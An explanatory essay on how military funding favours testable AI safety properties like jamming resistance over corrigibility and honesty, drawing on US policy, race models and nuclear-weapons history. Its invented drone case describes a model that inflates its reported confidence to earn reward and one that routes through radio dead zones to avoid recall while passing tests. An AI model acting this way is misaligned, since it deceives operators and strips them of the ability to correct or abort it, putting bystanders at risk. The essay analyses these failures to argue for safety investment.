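# How the pursuit of asymmetric military advantage shapes which AI safety properties get funded

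## Military advantage, defence money and the safety properties at issue

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm their builders and users did not intend. Armed forces fund some of this research because they need weapons that keep working under attack. But "dependable" can mean several things, and a buyer can pay for one and ignore the rest. The claim at issue is that a military seeking a decisive edge pays for the properties an enemy will test, such as resistance to jamming (drowning out a radio or navigation signal) and to adversarial inputs (data or objects an opponent crafts to make an AI system err). On this view, the same military neglects honesty and corrigibility, which is roughly whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

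If that is right, spending on "trustworthy" military AI could grow for years and leave some of the hardest safety problems about where they were. Most of the evidence is American, since the US defence department, the Pentagon, publishes far more of its strategies, budgets and testing rules than its main rivals do. (It now also uses the name Department of War.)

### Asymmetric advantage and the offsets

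An asymmetric advantage comes from a strength that the opponent cannot easily match or copy. An example is a weapon that makes the other side's tanks a liability, as opposed to having twice as many tanks. American planners call a strategy that seeks this kind of advantage an "offset". *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), from the think tank CNAS, explains an offset as a way for one force to overcome or mitigate another's advantages. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, gave the reasoning in a 2015 talk, saying that the United States had "never tried to match a great power tank for tank" (transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*).

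There have been three offsets, by the usual count. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the ground forces of the United States and its key allies. President Eisenhower thought that tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic nuclear arms, and the Pentagon turned to stealth and precision-guided weapons, which it hoped could destroy the second wave of an invasion. The Pentagon announced the third offset in November 2014, aiming it at China and Russia. Both had guided weapons of their own by then, and Work proposed to respond with AI and autonomy.

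Work described five building blocks on a single network. The first was learning machines for situations where people react too slowly, such as a cyber attack, electronic warfare or a missile arriving at Mach 6. The others were machines that help commanders decide, wearable electronics and other aids for soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons. He presented human control as part of the plan from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that Work assured an audience that the aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, and that nobody was building "Skynet", the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films.

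This history deserves some suspicion. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* points out that the labels "First" and "Second" came mostly after the fact, and that advocates of the third offset used them to make their case. A Soviet invasion never tested the earlier offsets either, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. These doubts matter less for a question about funding, because the offsets are still good evidence of what Pentagon leaders believe gives an advantage, and those beliefs shape their budgets.

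The Pentagon was the main funder of most of the technology behind the first two offsets, according to *AI and Autonomy Opportunities and Challenges* from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. By the third, as RAND recounts, most innovation was coming from the commercial sector, and Silicon Valley was not especially interested in selling to the military. This matters for who chooses a system's properties, because a department that funds a technology from the start can ask for the properties it wants, while a later customer mostly adapts what already exists. It also becomes harder to say what defence money changed, because that depends on counterfactual funding, meaning what would have been funded without it, and by whom.

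The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) directs investment towards America's "core asymmetric advantages", which it lists as AI computing, model innovation, entrepreneurial dynamism, capital markets, and operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work. The first four are strengths of the civilian economy, while the data belongs to the armed forces. The data fits the definition of asymmetry best, since a rival can build data centres but cannot reproduce that operational record. The list includes no safety property, and the strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment".

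The other document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June. It promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Work had been more modest in 2015, when he said the United States would not have an "enduring 40-year advantage" in these technologies and called its edge temporary.

Yet NSPM-11 also complicates the simple version of the claim. In it, the White House requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". One would expect a buyer with an enemy in mind to want the first two properties, but the other two concern people's control over their own machines. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) read the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution by an administration that had until then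 given AI companies a fairly free hand. That seems a fair reading of the assurance clauses, though the memorandum's first stated policy is still to speed up adoption. The value of requiring AI to be steerable and controllable depends on what those terms mean and whether the requirements carry over from the policy document to actual equipment.

### From requirement to purchase

The process usually starts with a requirement, a written statement of what a system must do. The military then buys and tests the system against that statement. For years, larger requirements went through a process called JCIDS, in which a council of senior officers validated documents drafted by the army, navy and other services. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) began shutting JCIDS down. Each service now settles its own requirements,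 while the council ranks the forces' "Key Operational Problems" once a year. A new board picks from the top of the ranking and recommends money from a reserve that starts with the 2027 budget. An engineering office takes the problems to industry and organises experiments.

A safety property is included at this stage if somebody writes it down. Losing drones to enemy jamming is plainly an operational problem and could rank high. The risk that a later version of a model might resist retraining is much harder to phrase as a gap in a campaign plan, however important it is. Jamming also fits an existing requirement. Survivability has long been one of the key performance parameters, the requirements considered essential to a system, and a briefing from CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, lists cyber attack and the electromagnetic spectrum among the threats a system must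 survive.

A written requirement can still be negotiable, however, even when it addresses a threat from a real enemy. When the Joint Staff wanted weapons to withstand hacking, it added a "cyber survivability endorsement" to the existing key parameter for survivability instead of creating a separate one for cybersecurity. As a result, according to NDIA's *CSE Support to Future and Legacy DoD Systems* (2021), a briefing for a defence industry association, programme managers could still trade cyber survivability against cost, schedule and performance.

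On paper, research comes after the requirement, though in practice it often starts before one exists. The Pentagon numbers its research and development money by stage, and it calls the first three stages (basic research, applied research and advanced technology development) science and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts them at $21.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, or 15 per cent of all research, development and testing money, which implies a total of roughly $143 billion. An unusual safety property has its best chance of funding at these stages, because a single research manager can fund work on it without any general having asked for it. The work can also end there, with a good paper that no weapons programme uses.

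CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed this early-stage spending around 2020 and found numerous programmes aimed at making AI robust, secure against deception and reasonable in its behaviour in the field. It also judged that most programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes. Budget descriptions are short and may leave out some of a team's work, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. CSET urged the Pentagon to work with companies on safety research in areas such as self-driving vehicles, and to prioritise robustness where the private sector had done little. A budget heavy on robustness could therefore reflect a sensible division of labour, with the military funding work that others will not.

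During development, programme managers start giving up some requirements. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives them more freedom to do so. Managers may trade away parts of a requirement for speed within set thresholds, and take larger trades to new "Capability Trade Councils". The strategy also favours systems that arrive sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement". There is a good case for this. The old process produced highly sophisticated weapons slowly and in small numbers, and a rigid requirement written without industry's advice can shut out a better product. But someone still has to decide which requirements to drop, and when the schedule slips, few people defend a property that makes no visible difference in a demonstration.

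Test and evaluation is the set of official trials and judgements that decide whether a system meets its requirements and works in realistic use. A system passes by default on any safety property that has no test. The Department of War wants its technical experts to help reduce the testing needed for certification and acceptance, and it has handed oversight of testing for most programmes back to the services that are buying the systems. It also plans to spend more on ranges, equipment and testers. Testing could well increase, therefore, while fewer outsiders check the results.

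Pentagon policy now treats commercial products as the default, and at purchase the military can choose only among the products on sale. A frontier AI model comes with the dispositions its developer trained into it. The buyer can compare vendors, write terms into the contract, adapt the model or add other safeguards, but it is too late to fund research that would have given the model a different character. The military will face this choice repeatedly, because the January strategy calls for it to have new models within 30 days of their public release.

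### Six properties and four official definitions

The White House defines four of the relevant safety properties in NSPM-11. The table gives the memorandum's wording and a plain meaning for each, and adds corrigibility and honesty.

| Property | Plain meaning | NSPM-11, section 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under stated conditions. | The ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" |
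| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance when conditions change, including when an enemy changes them on purpose. | The ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even outside the intended conditions |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and take corrective action. | Being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary |
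| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives |
| Corrigibility | The system is disposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting or evading it. | No definition |
| Honesty | The system does not assert what it represents as false, and does not try to create false beliefs. It can be honest and mistaken. | No definition |

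Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that studies whether a system's aims match the ones people meant to give it. Alignment researchers would accept the official definition of reliability but worry about the words "as required", because a system can satisfy its written requirement perfectly when the requirement leaves out something people cared about. Much alignment research starts from this problem.

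The difference is larger for robustness. Machine-learning researchers use the word to mean withstanding both accidental changes (a camera trained in summer and used in snow) and deliberate attacks. The official definition covers both without mentioning an adversary, though "adversarial attacks" appear a few lines earlier, in the definition of AI incident response. Alignment researchers also worry that a system could keep all its skill in new conditions but apply it to the wrong goal. A test of whether the system maintains "a level of performance" could miss this failure, depending on what the testers count as performance.

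Controllability, as officially defined, is a power people have over a system, whatever the system's attitude. A docile system could meet the definition, and so could a hostile one under strong enough restrictions. Alignment researchers have a similar concept called AI control, which means safeguards designed to hold even if the model is working against the people in charge. The official definition also doesn't specify which people have this power, and the operator (the person or unit using the system) and the developer (the company that trained it) can want different things. Other parts of the memorandum favour the government by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially alter such a system without official knowledge and approval.

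Steerability comes closest to alignment, because it covers "internal behavior" as well as outputs. Researchers use the term loosely, and it can mean a chatbot's readiness to take on a role or techniques that alter a model's internal activity while it runs. Whether steering a system makes it more corrigible depends on the objectives developers give it. If they shape it to pursue an objective with great persistence, they have steered it successfully but may have made it less corrigible, since it can't achieve the objective once it has been switched off. They could also make accepting correction one of the objectives, in which case successful steering would make the system corrigible. Officials could fund either approach and comply with the text.

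Neither "corrigibility" nor "honesty" appears in the unclassified memorandum. The omission suggests that the drafters did not think in these terms, or preferred others. It does not show that the Pentagon funds no work on either property, and the White House also ordered a classified annex. The nearest official language on honesty is a demand in the January strategy for "objectively truthful responses", which the Department of War aimed at ideological tuning. That demand concerns whether an answer is correct and free of slant, rather than whether it matches what the system itself represents as true, which is the concern of honesty.

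### One drone, several failures

An invented case helps to distinguish these properties. An armed drone is sent to find and strike a mobile radar inside a marked area. An onboard AI model flies the drone and identifies the target using a camera. Before launch, the crew can narrow the model's objective from air-defence equipment in general to one type of radar, and its behaviour changes accordingly, so the drone is steerable. An operator forty kilometres away monitors the drone by radio and can call off the strike until the enemy jams the link.

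If the drone crashes when it loses its link, it is not robust. It may still count as reliable if its requirement assumed a working link and it completed 99 of 100 test flights with the link working.

So the designers improve it. The new drone compares the ground below with a stored map, holds its course through the jamming, finds the radar and attacks as well as it would have with the link up. Two minutes before impact, a bus pulls in beside the radar. The operator sees it through another aircraft's camera and sends the abort command, but the jamming keeps it from reaching the drone. The drone is robust, but for the moment nobody can control it. The better it works under jamming, the longer it can fly without anyone able to control it.

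The designers could program it to turn back whenever the link drops. But the enemy could then defeat it easily by jamming the link, and an instruction fixed before launch is a poor substitute for being able to correct the system as it operates. They could also build a link that is harder to jam. Money for that would count as robustness in most budgets, but it would also improve controllability. Any attempt to sort defence spending by safety property has to allow for projects that serve more than one.

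Suppose the drone now has a narrow backup channel that the jamming does not reach. The channel can carry short text reports from the drone and the abort command to it, but not video. The drone reports a radar with 95 per cent confidence, although its own model's estimate is 55 per cent. In training, confident reports led to approved strikes, which earned reward, so the model learned to overstate its confidence. The abort command works every time, but the report gives the operator no reason to use it.

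Some controllability is also lost, because the official definition includes monitoring. The extent of the loss depends on whether the operator has another way to see what is happening. The false report may do little harm if a second aircraft is overhead, but otherwise the abort command is nearly useless.

A drone that mistakes a plywood decoy for a real target has a different problem. If its model is 95 per cent confident and it reports that figure, the drone is honest but not robust. Research on adversarial inputs might fix this, but it would do nothing for the drone that inflated its figure. The question of honesty hardly arises for a basic autopilot that only relays sensor readings, but it does once a model interprets the readings and composes the report.

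Corrigibility is the hardest of these properties to see from outside. If the drone turns for home when the jamming stops and the operator sends the abort command, it is controllable again, but whether it is corrigible depends on why it turned. Even a perfectly corrigible drone would have been uncontrollable during the jamming, because it could not have received the command. Suppose the abort signal goes to a separate circuit that takes over the controls, so the model has no part in the decision. Suppose also that training rewarded the model for every target destroyed and gave it nothing for a recalled flight. While people plan the route, the model cannot act on the resulting preference for avoiding recall. Then a software update lets it choose its own route, and it begins to favour valleys where the hills block the radio. The drone still obeys every abort command it receives, but it receives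 fewer of them. Both versions would pass an acceptance test in which someone sends the command on an open range and watches the drone turn round.

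## Why buyers seeking advantage might favour some safety properties

A buyer who watches both drones turn round on an open range cannot tell which one is corrigible, and so has little reason to pay extra for it. The same buyer gets a reminder of what jamming costs whenever the enemy switches on a transmitter. The argument that military buyers favour some safety properties over others generalises from this contrast:

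1. Defence buyers pay for what raises their chance of winning.
2. Safety properties differ in how much they raise it.
3. Buyers prefer properties they can test before they accept delivery.
4. Buyers give too little weight to harms that fall on others.
5. So some safety properties get less money than they are worth.

"Worth" here means worth to everyone affected, including the buyer. The conclusion follows even if nobody involved is careless or cynical.

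### Objections to each step

Militaries want to stay ahead of their competitors, or at least not fall behind, and CNAS (2021) concluded that they will generally pursue technologies that could help them fight. But they also spend heavily on things that don't help them fight, such as cleaning up old bases and keeping a legislator's local factory open. They also have to obey the law. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, says that American and international law require a human to answer for the use of force, whatever the weapon. So premise 1 is too strong as a general claim about defence budgets. It is more plausible for properties that no law requires and no constituency defends, and corrigibility nearly fits that description.

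One objection to premise 2 is that corrigibility and honesty also help to win, because nobody wins with a weapon that ignores orders or misleads its crew. They probably do help, but how much depends on how often their absence loses a fight. An enemy who finds that jamming works will jam every day, but has no easy way to trigger a model's reluctance to accept retraining, and a simple autopilot has no such reluctance. The difference in military value between resistance to jamming and these other properties shrinks as systems exercise more judgement. An AI planner that misled a headquarters could lose a campaign, so the premise is more likely to hold for today's drones than for systems that advise generals.

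Testing before delivery matters because it determines whether the contractor gets paid. Software has weakened that link, because a buyer who can repair a product later needs less proof in advance. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how the developers of Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield information system, refined the live system while units were fighting. However, developers repair the faults that people notice, and a crashed drone is much easier to notice than a model that overstates its confidence. Relying on later repairs also makes the buyer more dependent on the system accepting correction. That ought to make a military willing to pay more for corrigibility, if it sees the connection.

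Premise 4 describes what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A military's own soldiers may be the first harmed when its AI fails, but the harm can spread beyond them. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, assumes that developers who skip safety procedures move faster but alone suffer the setback if something goes wrong. That assumption fits a drone that crashes on its own base, but not a system that starts an unwanted war or one that nobody can shut down. Even inside one government, the office that would pay for a safety measure is rarely the one that would bear the losses from a disaster.

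A better reason to doubt premise 4 is that it may explain less than it seems to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each also wants to beat the others. In the paper's illustrative scenario, they finish in 18 months, while a common speed rule would extend the period to 69 months. Gan then removes the two motives one at a time. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent of the gap. These shares depend on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 per cent of the gap respectively. The model is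 of companies rather than buyers, and its inputs are assumptions, but the result suggests that a buyer who cared about outsiders as much as about itself might still neglect safety just because it wanted to win.

The conclusion also assumes that nobody else fills the gap. AI companies have commercial reasons to want models they can correct, so a military that leaves corrigibility to them could be dividing the labour sensibly. CSET suggested the reverse division for robustness. One reply is that the same rivalry affects everyone's spending. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition diverts human and AI labour from safety research to capabilities and fending off adversaries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies: splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts it from safety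 to speed. But defence money can enlarge the pool, so theory does not settle whether others will fill the gap.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a force flies 1,000 drone sorties a year, and the enemy jams 80 per cent of them. Unjammed sorties succeed 70 per cent of the time and jammed ones 20 per cent, so the overall success rate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20, or 30 per cent. A better navigation system raises success under jamming to 60 per cent, which lifts the overall rate to 62 per cent. If the buyer values each successful sortie at $1 million, the extra 320 successes are worth $320 million a year, which easily justifies a price of $50 million a year.

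Suppose a corrigibility measure at the same price cuts the annual chance that the drone's AI resists correction in a way that causes a $100 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $10 million a year, so the measure is worth $90 million a year to society. But the buyer would bear only a tenth of the loss, so the measure is worth only $9 million a year to the buyer. The buyer therefore doesn't buy it, and society is $40 million a year worse off than it would be with the measure.

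The result is sensitive to the inputs. For each assumption, the table gives the value at which the buyer would pay if the other assumptions stayed the same.

| Assumption | In the example | The buyer pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the loss | 10 per cent | above about 56 per cent |
| Size of the loss | $100 billion | above about $556 billion |
| Yearly risk before the measure, which removes nine-tenths of it | 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 180 |
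| Yearly cost of the measure | $50 million | below $9 million |
| Effect on sortie success | none | a gain of more than 4.1 percentage points |

The last row probably matters most in practice. If the measure also helped operators redirect drones in flight, and that raised success by five points, the buyer would pay for it even without considering the disaster. But if the measure delayed the drone's actions and lowered success by more than 0.9 points, the buyer would reject it even if it were free.

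The third row depends on belief as much as fact. Nobody has records of past accidents from which to calculate a yearly risk of this kind, so two honest officials could put it at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 and reach opposite decisions. They wouldn't disagree this much about jamming, because the force can count the drones it loses.

Buyers won't always fund robustness either. If the enemy jammed only one sortie in ten, the better navigation system would raise the success rate by four points, worth $40 million, and the buyer would refuse to pay $50 million for it. It becomes worth buying once the enemy jams more than one sortie in eight. The example therefore supports only the claim that militaries buy robustness when an enemy exploits the lack of it often enough to justify the price.

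### Racing, and what a lead buys

The example has a single buyer, but military buyers watch each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

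A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds danger in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n with n teams. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain and the added danger balance, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster, and five such teams choose 0.2. If the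 two enemies halve their enmity, they return to total safety.

A lead starts to matter once the teams can see one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The runner-up won't try to overtake if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 allows 0.8. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken.

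On average, though, seeing each other raises the two enemies' chance of disaster from one-half to two-thirds, because they often discover that they are close.

Later models keep the trade-off but relax the other assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology and adds luck, so the stronger state can lose. In the model, states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race, a more hopeful result than Armstrong and colleagues found.

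*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one competitor gets a large enough subsidy, the others can barely compete, so the subsidised competitor can spend freely on safety and a safe outcome becomes almost certain. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. Both results assume a fixed prize for winning. If extra performance is valuable in itself, as it usually is to an armed force, the leader has less reason to stop improving performance and spend on safety.

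In these results, a country with a very large lead gives up less by being cautious, and an American planner could fairly cite that in favour of the "decisive and enduring" advantage in NSPM-11. But a country that is level with its rival has to pass through smaller, more dangerous leads to reach one that large, and Robert Work expected the American edge to be temporary.

The leader's caution does not restrain its rival either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. When the two are nearly level, both race unless both fear losing control enough. When the gap is wide, the leader may find it rational to pause, while the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and keeps racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard holds back from a risky technology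 when the rivalry is moderate or its own abilities are poor, so the worry is a laggard that is both capable and hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioural evidence for this. Human players chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done.

The danger of a disaster can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose everything if a disaster occurs. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Of the two strategies compared, only racing is stable when the danger is low. Either racing or holding back can be stable at middling levels, and only holding back is stable at high levels. Fudenberg and Koh think the results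 might apply to the United States and China.

That is good news for anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous, provided the competitors think so too. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other side reacts. Armed forces routinely hide their capabilities, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will increase secrecy.

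None of these models separates robustness from corrigibility. In them, "safety" means anything that reduces a competitor's performance, so resistance to jamming would mostly count as performance. Jensen and colleagues call this reduction a safety tax, and point out that it can disappear where only safe systems perform well, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy an unsafe one. Similarly, making a drone jam-proof makes it both safer and more likely to reach its target. Making a drone wait for confirmation before it strikes may carry a heavy tax. If the models are roughly right, a competitive military will fund safety properties in order of their tax, lowest first.

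Funding the heavily taxed properties also might not reduce risk as much as funders hope. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* attributes this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. For example, a commander who can recall drones more reliably might send them on missions that were previously too dangerous. In the model, risk compensation can completely cancel the gain from a safety breakthrough, unless competitors are already pushing performance as far as they can.

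### The case for the cautious military

Horowitz would say that much of this misunderstands soldiers. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries", he told Schneider, and an unsafe or unreliable weapon does not work well. The people who use it may die if it fails. They also answer for what it does, which is hard for a commander to do when the weapon behaves unpredictably. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz adds that militaries like full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction, and that leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. An AI that resists correction leaves them with fewer options.

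On this view, the armed forces could be more demanding customers than civilians. A company can apologise for a chatbot's mistake and refund the customer. Civilians also readily trade control for convenience. Schneider, the civilian in the conversation, described tiring of approving each action by an AI coding tool and switching on a setting that skips the approvals.

Militaries, however, tend to be cautious about new technology. Horowitz reports that difficulty validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. In 2016, the general in charge of the US Air Force's bombers said that the new B-21 would have a crew, and that he liked having a person in the loop for nuclear missions. Survey research from about that time suggested that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Horowitz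 even counts excessive caution as a risk, citing Union generals in the American Civil War who distrusted repeating rifles that already worked.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, agrees that militaries have strong institutional reasons to field robust and secure systems. Equipment built to military standards often withstands more than its commercial equivalent but is larger, heavier or harder to use. Buyers who expect to face an enemy accept these drawbacks, while civilian buyers refuse them. This counts against the claim that competition always reduces safety, and it gives some reason to expect defence money to improve control as well as robustness.

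But Scharre also describes institutions that tolerate a great deal of danger. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash killing 19 people. The crews surely wanted an aircraft that worked, but the people deciding how many tests to run had a funding deadline to meet.

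Competition adds to this pressure. Work once asked what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions than people, but faster, and Scharre raised the question again with 80,000 Hours in 2025. A force that wants control may give some of it up because it expects the enemy to do the same. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, which lowers the bar for military use.

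Horowitz also qualifies his case. Early enthusiasm for a technology can make people trust it too much, and a country that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike may be tempted to automate them. He worries less about rogue drone swarms than about senior leaders who trust AI advice too much, because the training and procedures that discipline troops in the field may not apply to those leaders. If he is right, militaries are more cautious about weapons than about advisory systems, where honesty matters most.

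Caution leads to safety funding only when the military wants a system badly enough to pay for making it trustworthy. Otherwise, a commander who distrusts the system can leave it in the hangar, which avoids the danger but funds no research. In the invented example, if commanders refused to fly the improved drones without the corrigibility measure and had no other way to do the job, the measure would be worth up to $620 million a year to them, the value of every successful sortie. That is far more than its $50 million cost. But they would first have to know about the defect, which could be hard to notice because the drone that prefers valleys without radio reception obeys every command it receives.

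## Earlier cases: nuclear weapons, secure computers and Patriot missiles

American leaders already understood that a nuclear weapon could go disastrously wrong. They wanted weapons that would always work when the president gave the order and never go off at any other time. These demands conflict, because a device that prevents accidental detonation can malfunction and keep the warhead from going off on command.

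In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, turned "never" into numerical limits, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints. A warhead's chance of detonating prematurely could be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a fire, crash or other abnormal event. The panel that wrote the report, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, conceded that nobody could confirm such odds for every contingency.

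Engineers therefore relied on design. In 1972 Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, developed a system with two "strong links", switches that isolate the firing circuit. One closes only when it receives a code from the operator, the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. If each switch fails to block stray energy in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, and the switches fail independently, both fail in fewer than one in a million. A "weak link" in the same enclosure is supposed to break in a fire before the strong links do, leaving the warhead unable to detonate.

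The panel described this system as relatively simple and inexpensive. Yet at the start of 1990 only about 52 per cent of the stockpile had it, because the upgrade programme had a limited budget and the government gave priority to building new weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, records that Sandia questioned the safety of weapons on alert aircraft in 1974. The defence secretary took one of these weapons, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, off alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern had become public. If a military first funds the safety properties that reduce performance least, this system should have been among the first to be funded.

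### Coded locks

Strong links do little to stop a soldier who decides to use the weapon without orders. To prevent that, the United States developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a warhead from working until someone enters the right number. By the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them assigned to allied aircraft and missiles. Stevens dates the arrival of the locks to 1960–62, so the work began before any president had ordered it.

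The order came on 6 June 1962. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American units. A memorandum from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, set out four things a lock might do:

1. stop a deranged individual;
2. satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
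3. prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because that would require a warhead that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

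The main technical objection, which concerned "always", was that rushing development-quality hardware into the field might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were simple and that people now generally agreed they would not reduce reliability. A locked weapon would still be useless if the number never arrived, but he pointed out that any channel able to carry the order to fire could also carry the number. In an emergency, leaders could also release the number to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness. That answer made the locks easier for commanders to accept, but it also meant that the locks provided only as much control as political leaders chose to keep.

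Kennedy was offered five versions of the project. The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft normally kept on alert. He chose the widest, at $23.4 million, which Wiesner expected to be finished by August 1964. The money was to come from a supplement to the budget of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the warheads, so the armed forces did not have to cut squadrons or ships to pay for it. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an archive of papers on nuclear command, lists a March 1963 document giving the project the highest national priority.

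Outside Europe the locks spread more slowly. The United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, a land-based long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report. In 1990 the Drell panel was satisfied with use controls on the Air Force's missiles and bombs. Navy submarine crews, however, received the authority to launch from outside the boat but could physically launch without any outside information.

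The likely reason is the same problem the invented drone had under jamming. If a submarine needs a code to fire, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications. The Navy relied on procedures instead. The panel was impressed by the care the Navy took with them, but suggested that someone evaluate whether to continue the arrangement.

### The Trident II warhead

The W88, the warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, involved a plainer trade-off between safety and performance. Inside a warhead, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core. An accident that sets off the explosive can turn the plutonium into breathable dust and contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, even without a nuclear blast. To reduce this danger, the laboratories had developed an insensitive explosive that takes an impact of 1,200 miles an hour or more to detonate, compared with about 100 for the conventional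 kind. But it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

In 1983 officials chose the conventional explosive because they wanted the missile to keep its maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. The safer explosive would have required a modest cut in the power of each warhead, perhaps 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Officials also judged the safety benefit almost insignificant, because the Navy handles and deploys these missiles in isolated places. That was a reasonable argument if they were right about the odds of an accident.

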